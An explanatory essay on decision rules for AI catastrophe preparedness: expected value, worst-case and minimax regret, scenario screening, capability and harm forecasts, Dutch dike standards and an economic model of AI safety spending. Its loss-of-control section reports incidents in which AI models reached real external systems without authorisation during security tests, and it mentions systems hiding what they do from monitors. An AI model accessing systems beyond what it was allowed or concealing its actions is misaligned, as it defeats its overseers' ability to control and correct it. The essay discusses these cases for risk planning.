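# When AI preparedness should plan for the worst case and when it should not

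## The planning problem and the rules for solving it

AI preparedness consists of the measures governments and AI developers take in advance to make an AI catastrophe less likely or less harmful. Examples include testing models for dangerous abilities before release and keeping an emergency team ready to shut a system down. Every measure costs money, and drastic ones, such as halting deployment, also deprive society of any good the technology would have done in the meantime.

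A planner can err by preparing for a catastrophe that never comes, which wastes money and forgoes benefits, or by failing to prepare for one that does, which may allow irreparable harm. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes the same tradeoff in medicine and climate policy. A doctor chooses between watching a patient who may fall ill and treating that patient aggressively, with side effects. A government chooses between moderate cuts in greenhouse gases, which are cheaper now but leave more warming later, and aggressive ones. Manski argues that recognising the tradeoff does little to help either of them decide. The right choice depends on how large the harms on each side are, so somebody has to quantify them.

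Planning for an AI catastrophe is also difficult because experts disagree about how likely one is, and some doubt that anyone can put a number on it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose with incomplete knowledge, offers several rules for this situation. The rules often lead to different choices, and a small worked example shows why.

### Options, scenarios and losses

An *option* is a measure, or a package of measures, the planner could choose. A *scenario* is one way the future could turn out, described well enough to estimate losses under it. The *loss* of an option in a given scenario is the cost of its measures plus the damage that still occurs. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) recounts how the statistician Leonard Savage explained this way of setting out a decision in 1951 with the example of whether to carry an umbrella, where the consequences of each act depend on facts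 the person does not yet know.

The figures in this table are inventions for illustration, in arbitrary units. No study of real AI measures stands behind them.

| Option (invented losses) | Quiet | Serious incident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic monitoring | 1 | 60 | 1000 |
| Targeted programme | 10 | 25 | 600 |
| Maximum programme (halts deployment) | 300 | 310 | 500 |

Nothing goes wrong in the quiet future, so the first column shows only the cost of each option. Subtracting that cost from the other columns gives the damage. A catastrophe does 999 units of damage under basic monitoring, 590 under the targeted programme and 200 under the maximum programme. The maximum programme, which halts deployment, therefore prevents about four fifths of the damage that would occur under basic monitoring, but it costs society 300 units whether or not the catastrophe happens.

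Before applying any rule, the planner can remove *dominated* options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. Suppose a fourth proposal copies the targeted programme but adds duplicate paperwork, and loses 15, 25 and 600 in the three futures. It is never better than the targeted programme and is worse in the quiet future, so the planner can drop it. The statistician Abraham Wald formalised this idea in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), calling an option "admissible" if no other is uniformly better. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports near-consensus among researchers that dominated options should be removed first, provided that finding them requires no resources. Without this step, two of the standard rules would rank the paperwork version equal to the original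 because they use only extreme figures, even though it loses 5 more units in the quiet future, the most ordinary of the three.

All three original options remain, because each is the best in one column. According to Dominitz and Manski, there is no optimal way to choose among the remaining options, and at most there are reasonable ways.

### Expected value, and where the probabilities come from

The most widely discussed reasonable way to choose an option is by *expected value*, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If L(a, s) is the loss from option a in scenario s, and p(s) is the probability of that scenario, the planner picks the option with the smallest sum of p(s) × L(a, s) over all scenarios.

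If the chance of a serious incident is 5% and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, the chance of the quiet future is 94.9%. Basic monitoring then has an expected loss of 0.949 × 1 + 0.05 × 60 + 0.001 × 1000, or about 5, which is lower than the targeted programme's expected loss of about 11. If the chance of catastrophe rises to 3% and the chance of a serious incident stays at 5%, monitoring's expected loss rises to about 34, of which catastrophe accounts for 30. The targeted programme then has the lower expected loss, at about 28. The maximum programme's expected loss is above 300 in both cases.

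An adviser who believes the first probability and a colleague who believes the second will recommend different programmes, even though both do the arithmetic correctly. Manski calls contradictory predictions like these, each resting on its own assumptions, "dueling certitudes". He lists them among the habits that lead policy analysts to express more confidence than their evidence supports.

Sound probabilities usually come from counting. A fire insurer has records of many thousands of houses and can estimate how many will burn next year, though not which ones. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used *risk* for measurable cases like this and *uncertainty* for cases that nobody can measure. (Everyday speech, including the phrase "AI risk", uses "risk" for both.) According to Knight, a case usually can't be measured because it is close to unique, so there are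 no similar cases to count. A large AI catastrophe is a case of uncertainty in Knight's sense, because there is no record of past ones from which to calculate a frequency.

Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty does not by itself rule out using expected value. Knight conceded that the distinction makes no difference to how people act when only a single case is at issue, because they turn their opinion into odds of so many successes in so many trials and feel about those odds as they would about any others. But he thought hardly any intelligent person treats a case as wholly isolated unless the decision stakes an entire fortune or a life. The largest AI catastrophes look like that exception, because a society that loses everything cannot recover later, as an insurer that misjudges one house can recover on the others.

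So a planner may use a probability that rests on judgement alone, but cannot expect others to share it. The invented example shows how much can depend on whether they do.

### The worst-case rule

When prior probabilities do not exist, or the decision-maker does not know them, Wald thought it reasonable in general to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is the *worst-case rule*. Economists call it maximin when they count in gains, because it maximises the minimum gain, and minimax when they count in losses. In symbols, the planner finds the largest L(a, s) in each row and picks the row where this loss is smallest.

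The worst losses in the table are 1000 for monitoring, 600 for the targeted programme and 500 for the maximum programme, so the worst-case rule selects the maximum programme. Its loss is 100 units lower than the targeted programme's if the catastrophe comes and 290 units higher if the future is quiet, but the 290 does not affect the choice.

Wald modelled the decision as a game against Nature, in which the planner acts as if Nature wanted to do the most harm, though he granted that Nature can hardly be said to want anything. He also proved that, under fairly weak conditions, the worst-case choice is the expected-value choice for the "least favourable" probabilities, those under which even the best available option does as badly as possible. In the invented table, these probabilities make the catastrophe certain, so a planner who follows the worst-case rule chooses as if sure that the catastrophe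 was coming. By comparison, with the serious incident still at 5%, expected value favours the maximum programme only when the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 74%.

That may be the right way to behave in some situations, but it is a strong commitment, and it is easy to miss because no probability appears in the rule.

### Regret

Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and, according to Giocoli, found the rule in this form ultra-pessimistic and without serious justification. One of his complaints was that, in some cases, a person following the rule would act as if in complete ignorance no matter how much they experimented.

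The invented table is such a case. Suppose the planner could pay 1 unit for a perfect forecast of which scenario will occur, and then choose the best option for that scenario. The losses, including the fee, would be 2, 26 and 501. The maximum programme never loses more than 500, so a planner who follows the worst-case rule must turn the forecast down, even though it would save 298 units in the quiet future.

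Savage's alternative was to apply the same logic to a different quantity. *Regret* is the loss from an option in a scenario minus the loss from the best option in that same scenario:

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest loss that any option achieves in s.

*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in each column is its loss minus the best achievable loss in that column. The best achievable losses in the three columns are 1, 25 and 500. Savage called regret "loss", which makes the early literature confusing.

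| Option (invented regrets) | Quiet | Serious incident | Catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic monitoring | 0 | 35 | 500 | 500 |
| Targeted programme | 9 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Maximum programme | 299 | 285 | 0 | 299 |

Minimax regret selects the targeted programme. It would also favour buying the forecast, since that leaves a regret of only 1 in every column.

The last column shows the two mistakes every preparedness planner faces, neglect and over-preparation. The 500 beside monitoring is the loss a planner would have avoided by preparing to the maximum before a catastrophe. The 299 beside the maximum programme is the loss from preparing that much when nothing happens. The worst-case rule does not use the second figure.

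Savage's defence of minimax regret suits public decisions particularly well. He argued that an individual does not need the rule, because a single person always has some beliefs about what is likely and can act on them. Members of a group hold different beliefs, and nobody has the standing to say whose should count. For a group, minimax regret is a compromise that keeps what Savage called "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion" as low as possible. The three columns can represent three colleagues, each certain of a different future. Judged by each colleague's own beliefs, the targeted programme has a regret of 9 units for the first, 0 for the second and 100 for the third. Either of the other programmes would have a regret of at least 299 for one of them. The argument has some force for AI, where governments, developers and their critics hold very different beliefs. But the rule has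 defects. For example, adding a new option can change its choice among the existing ones.

### Why the rules disagree

All three rules use the same table, so their disagreement comes from what each requires the planner to know and which mistake each guards against.

| Rule | Choice in the invented example | What the planner must know | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Monitoring if catastrophe has probability 0.1%; targeted programme at 3% | Every loss and every probability | A poor result on average |
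| Worst-case rule | Maximum programme | The largest loss from each option | Ending up with a worse disaster than necessary |
| Minimax regret | Targeted programme | Every loss, but no probabilities | Falling far short of the best choice, by too much preparation or too little |

The worst-case rule requires the least information. A planner needs only the catastrophe column, and a clear ranking of its entries is enough without exact figures. Expected value requires the most information, but it is the only one of the three rules that distinguishes a remote danger from a likely one. Minimax regret treats a scenario the same whether its chance is one in a million or one in two. Ignoring a trustworthy probability wastes information, but inventing one to satisfy the formula is worse. Which mistake is the greater danger depends on the catastrophe, and a preparedness plan need not use the same rule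 for all of them.

### When the losses are in dispute too

So far we have taken the losses in the table as given, but in practice people also disagree about whether a measure would work. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term *deep uncertainty* for situations where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model that links actions to outcomes, or how to value the outcomes. Dominitz and Manski use the term more narrowly, as a synonym for Knight's uncertainty, in which the planner can list the scenarios and lacks only their probabilities. The wider sense fits AI better.

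Changing one cell of the table can change which programme each rule selects. Suppose critics are right that the targeted programme would do nothing to soften a catastrophe. Its loss there is then 1009 (the 10 units it costs plus the full 999 of damage), and its largest regret rises from 100 to 509. Minimax regret now selects the maximum programme. Expected value, with catastrophe at 3%, returns to basic monitoring because the targeted programme no longer justifies its cost. A dispute about whether one measure works is therefore enough to make two sensible rules select programmes at opposite ends of the table. Minimax regret does not use probabilities, but it is still vulnerable to an error of this kind.

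One response is to look for a *robust plan* instead of the best option under a single set of figures. A robust plan does acceptably well across a wide range of scenarios or probabilities, even if it is best in none. Lempert and colleagues use computers to search for such plans over anything from hundreds to millions of scenarios. The targeted programme could fairly be called robust under the original figures, because it is never the worst option in any column, but not under the critics' figure. The planner also has to decide what counts as "acceptably well".

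The list of scenarios needs as much care as the losses. Dominitz and Manski regard drawing up a realistic list as the part of the problem that calls for intelligence, and they warn against making it too short or too long. A list that is too short makes good options look dominated. If the planner deletes the catastrophe column from the original table, the maximum programme loses 300 and 310 in the remaining scenarios while monitoring loses 1 and 60, so the planner rejects the maximum programme before applying any rule. Making the list too long gives weight to possibilities that credible evidence has already excluded. For example, the planner could add a fourth column in which a halt to deployment lets a less careful rival take the lead. If the maximum programme loses 1200 there and the other two lose no more than in a serious incident, the worst-case rule chooses the targeted programme instead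 of the maximum one. Whether that column belongs in the table depends on evidence about rivals and about AI, which decision theory does not provide.

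## Choosing which AI catastrophes to plan for

Planners should separate at least four kinds of AI catastrophe: cyberattack on infrastructure, biological misuse, loss of control over AI systems, and cascading failure. These have little in common except the technology, and they differ in evidence, warning time and remedies. Treating them as one category would hide which measures help against which, since a stock of vaccines, for example, is no use when a power grid fails.

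### Four kinds of catastrophe

Criminals and governments already attack computer networks, so for *cyberattacks* a planner can start from the record of ordinary attacks and estimate what AI adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a method in which researchers pick a representative attack, break it into steps, set a baseline for the attack without AI, and use models' test results to estimate how much AI changes each step. For example, a gang might use AI to collect email addresses, write malicious code and compose convincing messages to small firms. Each step then takes less time and skill, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. A planner could analyze an attack on a power grid the same way, though it would have more steps. Smaller attacks would probably come first and give some warning. The remedies, such as backups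 and manual controls, also work against attackers who do not use AI.

*Biological misuse* means using AI to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Past pandemics give some idea of the losses, but Phillips-Robins notes in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022) that their death tolls follow a power law, in which the largest events dwarf all the others. A record without a very large pandemic is therefore a poor guide. It is harder to establish how much AI would help an attacker. According to Ziosi and colleagues, few tests involve representative numbers of human participants, and realistic tests are slow, costly and sometimes a security risk. Without good tests, the first warning might be an outbreak. Developers can block dangerous help, while disease surveillance and vaccine capacity limit the damage from an outbreak, whatever the pathogen's origin.

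*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. There are no historical data on such a catastrophe, so researchers study small failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. The fourth dated from January 2026 and was found only months later. The cases show that containment can fail without anyone noticing, but they are weak evidence that a model would try to escape, because these models had been given no reason to think the targets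 were real. Monitors that catch small failures could give early warning, but there may be no warning at all if a system hides what it is doing. Remedies such as monitoring and shutdown procedures must therefore be in place beforehand, mostly inside the companies.

A *cascading failure* could happen if many organisations rely on the same model, or on models that react to one another, so that one fault spreads through all of them. It doesn't require an attacker or a disobedient system. Evidence about this risk is thin. Ziosi and colleagues report that most tests examine models in isolation and that standard ways of finding hazards cope badly with complex interactions. Smaller outages may give warning. Using several suppliers helps, and so does being able to run essential services by hand, which is also a defence against cyberattack.

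Within each kind, a planner can work forwards from something AI can do to the harm it might cause, or backwards from a harm to its possible causes. Planners can get ideas from databases of past AI incidents, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that voluntary reporting favours incidents that attract publicity, and that ready-made lists of risks can look more complete than they are. They also find that developers' safety plans focus more on what models can do than on where people deploy them. For example, a model with access to a bank's payment system needs a different scenario from the same model answering questions.

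### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

Current estimates cover both how capable AI will become and how much harm it will do, and the two are easy to confuse. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected this, saying that people will probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong aims unless AI companies slow down substantially. Very capable AI, loss of control and mass death are separate events, so a forecast of one should not be treated as a forecast of the next.

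*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's capability forecasts of 10 November. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) gives a capability forecast from Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his forecast of harm. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the danger from existing models on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

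| Source | Kind | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Capability | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | Capability | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Ege Erdil, in Patel | Capability | The same | About 20% |
| Christiano, in Patel | Capability | AI able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |
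| Christiano, in Mowshowitz | Harm | A disastrous outcome, if developers press ahead as fast as they can | 50% |
| Jurkovic and colleagues | Harm | Catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models as of July 2026 | Low (no figure) |

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI systems with a fixed stock of computing power could keep speeding up AI research, with each improvement making the next one easier. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even so, Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo consider their probabilities fairly close and agree that society needs a plan either way.

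The faster forecasts deserve wide margins. The largest influence on the AI Futures update was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put the company's progress at about twice its historical pace, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. The forecasters' own estimates have also changed quickly. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found measured progress running at about 65% of the pace in their published scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, the group judged that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of that scenario. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had put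 the probability of a speed-up that large below 4%.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the July models posed a low risk of harm. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, rather than that safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and covered a single document, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though the company removed nothing. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about the danger but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. So the main reason for thinking the risk is low today is that the models'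 abilities are limited, and forecasters expect those abilities to grow.

A planner can connect the two kinds of forecast by multiplying the probability of a capability by the probability of catastrophe given that capability. Christiano's two figures cannot be combined this way, because the second depends on developers racing ahead, not on the first event. In an invented example, one adviser puts the capability at 20% and the chance of catastrophe given that capability at 1%, while another puts both at 50%. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe are 0.2% and 25%, a 125-fold gap. The disagreement about timing accounts for a factor of only 2.5. The remaining factor of 50 comes from disagreement about how AI would behave and whether people could control it, which is also where Erdil and Kokotajlo differ.

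### A number, a range or neither

When estimates differ this widely, a planner can pick one probability, state a range or refuse to give any figure. Dominitz and Manski argue against picking one probability by citing what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

A survey shows how the law works. Suppose 60% of people answer and half of them say yes. With no assumption about the rest, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If the share who would say yes among those who didn't answer is within 10 percentage points of the share among those who did, the range narrows to 46–54%. Assuming the two shares are equal gives exactly 50%. Each step narrows the answer by adding an assumption that the survey did not test, and surveying more people would not help if the same proportion stayed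 silent. AI incident databases have a severe form of this problem because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

Dominitz and Manski make the same objection to the Bayesian practice of using subjective probabilities where knowledge is missing. They see little credible basis in such cases for choosing a prior, the probability a Bayesian starts from before seeing the evidence. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, goes further and argues that for some AI technologies neither the probability nor the impact of harm can be calculated.

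Bayesians reply that nobody can avoid using probabilities, because every choice implies one. Phillips-Robins compares the policymaker to a pedestrian at a crossing, for whom waiting is as much a decision as walking. Someone who does nothing about a danger is treating it as too unlikely or too small to justify acting. Phillips-Robins argues that since people will use probabilities anyway, they should state them and try to improve them.

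This reply is right that inaction is a choice, but a choice implies only a range of probabilities. In the invented table of losses, with the probability of a serious incident at 5%, the targeted programme has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of catastrophe is between about 1.7% and 74%. A planner who chooses it by expected value reveals only a belief that the probability is somewhere in that range. A forecast of 2% to 50% is therefore enough to settle the choice, despite being very wide. A forecast of 0.1% to 3% is much narrower but does not settle it, because the range includes the 1.7% threshold, so further research would be worth funding in that case.

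Some organisations use words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims, two at "unlikely" and two at "somewhat unlikely". Four reasons of modest strength can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but not if they would all miss the same hidden flaw, and words make it hard to check which is true. A numerical range is usually better if it states the assumption behind each end. It avoids the false precision that Ziosi and colleagues warn about, and other people can still argue with it.

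### How unlikely is unlikely enough to ignore?

The estimated probability of a scenario can range down to almost zero, so planners also need to know when to drop one. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, proposes that the worse an outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In the rule's simplest form, a scenario a thousand times worse must be a thousand times less likely. Price was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday. He argues that wrongly dismissing such a danger would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it, so those who want to dismiss it carry the heavier burden of proof. He adds that official confidence can be badly wrong. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about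 1 in 100.

Price offers the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one in 10 million flights.

The figure does not work well for screening scenarios. It is a rate per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent to a flight. The choice of unit matters, because one in 10 million per century is about a hundred times stricter than one in 10 million per year. Nobody can show that an unprecedented event has a probability below one in 10 million, either, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is larger than that. The rule can therefore never remove a scenario that someone has labeled an extinction risk.

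The asymmetry also depends on what taking a scenario seriously involves. A false alarm wastes little if the response is a month of study, but a lot if the response is halting deployment. In the invented table, the largest regret is 299 from over-preparing and 500 from neglect, a gap far too small to justify ignoring either. Price's rule is a good reason to investigate a scenario, but it does not show that preparing for it deserves funding.

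### Pascal's mugging

If money did follow automatically, anyone could claim the budget by inventing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems worth the money. Phillips-Robins cites the legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction, $600 trillion. At a probability of one in 10 million, the expected loss is $60 million. If someone counts future generations and makes the loss a thousand times larger, the expected loss rises to $60 billion, even though they have learned nothing new about the danger. Posner's own example was the suggestion that particle accelerators might create a form of matter that would crush the planet.

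A simple defence is to ignore every probability below some threshold. The US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks as zero. But any threshold is arbitrary, and people can avoid it by splitting one danger into ten smaller ones that each fall below it. Phillips-Robins also describes a philosophical problem. Most people would accept a very slightly lower chance of success in return for saving vastly more lives. If each such trade multiplies the chance by 0.99999, a million trades reduce it to about 1 in 22,000, and further trades reduce it more. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which of those small, sensible trades was the mistake.

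Another defence is to cap the loss. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that without a cap, under certain assumptions, sufficiently likely extremes make the expected loss from climate change infinite, which implies spending nearly all of society's income on prevention. Capping the loss at the value of human survival keeps the expected loss finite. The answer then depends heavily on what value the planner chooses, and people disagree about it by large factors.

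A Bayesian can instead trust a claim less as it grows. Suppose a type of programme usually changes the number of deaths by around 10 in either direction (a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10), and the error in any estimate is as large as the estimate itself. A claim of x lives saved should then be adjusted to 100x / (100 + x²). A claim of 10 lives becomes 5, a claim of 100 becomes about 1, and a claim of 1,000 becomes about 0.1, so exaggerating a large claim makes the adjusted figure smaller. But this method discounts real extremes as heavily as invented ones. Anyone who had judged pandemic warnings by ordinary flu seasons would have discounted Covid-19 to almost nothing. The discount is least reliable where extremes are common, as they are in pandemics.

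Phillips-Robins proposes that government agencies start with numerical estimates but require a plausible argument in words whenever the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. This remedy gives the planner the most discretion. That is also its weakness, because a vivid story can persuade people who would have doubted the estimate.

### A test for admitting a scenario

The argument in words needs some structure if it is to do better than storytelling. A planner can admit a scenario when it meets three conditions:

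1. Someone has written down a causal path, step by step, from the present to the loss.
2. Each step has some evidence behind it, such as an incident, a test result, a close parallel from another field or an expert judgement with its reasons.
3. Including the scenario would change at least one decision.

A mugger will find it harder to produce evidence for every step than to claim a larger loss. Price's principle still applies to how much evidence the planner demands. For a very large loss, a laboratory result or a good parallel should be enough, because waiting for a real case could mean waiting until the catastrophe happens.

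Here is how loss of control fares on the first two conditions:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A model has harmful aims that its developer has missed | Anthropic rates severe, pervasive cases very unlikely; Jurkovic and colleagues find the evidence inadequate to rule misalignment out |
| It reaches systems outside the developer's control | Four small cases in tests, after a misconfiguration |
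| It can do catastrophic damage there | Abilities still limited in July 2026; capability forecasts run from 2027 to 2040 and beyond |
| People cannot stop it in time | No real case; drills could provide evidence |

No step is proven, and the last is close to guesswork. The scenario still passes because each step has some support or could soon be tested, and because monitoring and shutdown procedures take time to build. The AI version of the particle-accelerator disaster, in which a machine accidentally discovers planet-destroying physics, fails the second condition. So does any scenario that offers "the AI finds a way" in place of an explanation for a step.

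The third condition keeps the list short. If two cyberattack scenarios call for the same backups and manual controls in the same amounts, planners can drop one of them. They can also drop a scenario if no available measure would reduce its harm, unless it is a reason to avoid some action altogether. Scenarios that do change decisions need the closest checking, because adding a single scenario can reverse a minimax-regret choice.

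Planners should keep rejected scenarios on file and note which step lacked evidence, so that they can reconsider a scenario after a new incident or test result. The test cannot help with catastrophes nobody has thought of. As Dominitz and Manski point out, decision theory deals only with possibilities someone has listed in advance. A plan therefore also needs some general capacity, such as emergency staff and working communications, that does not depend on guessing the right disaster.

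## Setting a budget by expected value

Once a scenario is on the list, the planner must decide how much to spend against it. The table of losses listed three fixed programmes, but a real budget can be any size. Under the expected-value rule, the planner keeps adding money as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. Since the 1950s, the Netherlands has used this reasoning to help set the height of its dikes, and the economist Charles Jones has applied it to AI.

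### How high to build a dike

In February 1953, a storm flood in the south-western Netherlands killed more than 1,800 people. The government's Delta Commission asked the mathematician David van Dantzig to work out how high the dikes should be. Engineers had once built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record, but van Dantzig's *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956) explained that tide records showed no practical upper limit to a flood. At Hook of Holland, where reliable records began in 1888, high tides became about half as likely with each additional 21 to 25 cm of height. A higher dike therefore makes a flood less likely but never impossible, so somebody has to decide how high to build it.

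Van Dantzig's answer was to minimise the cost of building plus the expected cost of future floods. In the simplest version, raising a dike by h metres costs k per metre and lowers the yearly probability of a flood from P0 to P0·exp(−αh), where α measures how quickly extra height reduces the danger. A flood destroys property worth V, so the expected loss each year is P0·exp(−αh)·V. A fund that earns interest at rate δ can cover that loss every year, indefinitely, if it starts with the yearly loss divided by δ. The total to minimise is

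kh + P0·V·exp(−αh)/δ.

One more metre costs k. It also shrinks the fund, at a rate of α·P0·V·exp(−αh)/δ. The best height is where the two are equal:

h = (1/α) · ln(αP0V/(δk)).

Suppose a dike has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year (P0), α is 3, the land behind it holds property worth 20 billion (V), the interest rate is 3% (δ) and each metre of added height costs 100 million (k). The expression inside the logarithm is 200, so h is about 1.8 metres, and the chance of failure falls to 1 in 20,000 a year. The work costs about 180 million and reduces the fund needed for future floods from 6.7 billion to about 33 million.

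These figures are invented, but they show why the method suits dikes. The best height depends on the logarithm of the damage, V, so doubling V adds only about 23 cm and multiplying it by ten adds 77 cm. A planner with a poor estimate of the damage will still build a dike of roughly the right height. This helped van Dantzig, who could not settle the value of human life. He suggested multiplying V by some factor to cover lives and social disruption, tried a factor of two, and left the final choice to the responsible authorities.

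Other inputs were also uncertain, including how fast the dikes were sinking. Van Dantzig gave each one the most unfavourable value that was still realistic, which added some worst-case reasoning to the expected-value calculation. With every input at that value, the dike should withstand a sea level of 6.73 metres. He thought that combination rather pessimistic and judged about 6 metres safe enough. He also doubted whether an average was the right guide at all, since a country does not face enough comparable disasters for its losses to average out.

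### How the Dutch standards work today

Van Dantzig's solution kept the probability of a flood the same after each round of building, a mistake that went uncorrected for about half a century. As a country grows richer it has more to lose, so the flood probability it accepts should fall over time. *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006) called the solution "incomplete and wrong".

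In 2008, a second Delta Committee recommended making every protection standard ten times stricter, at an estimated cost of €11.5 billion. Using the corrected method, Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014) found in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* that only three regions needed stricter standards, which would cost €3.7 billion. The government accepted this, and the committee's chairman later agreed. The standards were still uncertain, because the top of the 80% confidence interval for an area's efficient flood probability was, on average, five times the bottom. In the invented example, a fivefold difference corresponds to only about half a metre of dike.

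The current standards took effect on 1 January 2017, according to the Dutch government's Delta Programme. They do not rest on expected value alone. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection, a Dutch expert body, describes three considerations:

- **Individual risk.** Nobody behind a dike should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. If 1% of people caught in a flood would die and nobody could leave in time, the dike may fail at most once in 1,000 years on average. In a small, deep polder, where 10% might die, the limit is once in 10,000 years.
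- **Costs and benefits.** Analysts find the cheapest combination of building costs and flood losses, counting each death as a loss of €6.7 million. If this gives a stricter standard than the individual limit, the stricter one applies.
- **Large death tolls.** The government also considered the chance of a flood that kills very many people, and this affected the standards for six stretches of dike.

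The individual limit determines the standard for about a third of the stretches. It protects people in places with too little property for a cost-benefit calculation alone to justify a higher dike. AI planners could adopt a similar limit, but they would struggle to show that anyone had met it, because they have no data comparable to the tide records.

### Jones's budget for AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the *value of a statistical life*, which government agencies use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Economists estimate it from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce a small risk of death. American agencies use about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

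In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption, c, and spending on AI safety, x, over a period of about ten years. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability p(x). If it doesn't, people go on to enjoy future wellbeing worth W. They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − p(x))·β·W,

where u(c) is the wellbeing from consumption now and β discounts the future. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

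u′(c) = −p′(x)·β·W.

The left side is the wellbeing people lose by consuming one dollar less. The right side is what they gain from the lower risk that the dollar buys. This is the same balance as in the dike formula, and Jones rearranges it into a more convenient form:

s/(1 − s) = η × p × v.

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by yearly consumption of $56,000 gives a v of about 180. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1% for the risk. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending about 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

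In Jones's full model, the risk falls with spending along the same exponential curve as in the dike formula, except that some of the risk remains however much people spend. In the baseline case, the risk without any spending is 1%, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion, so the baseline budget would be nearly $5 trillion a year.

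| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

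Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

### What the money buys

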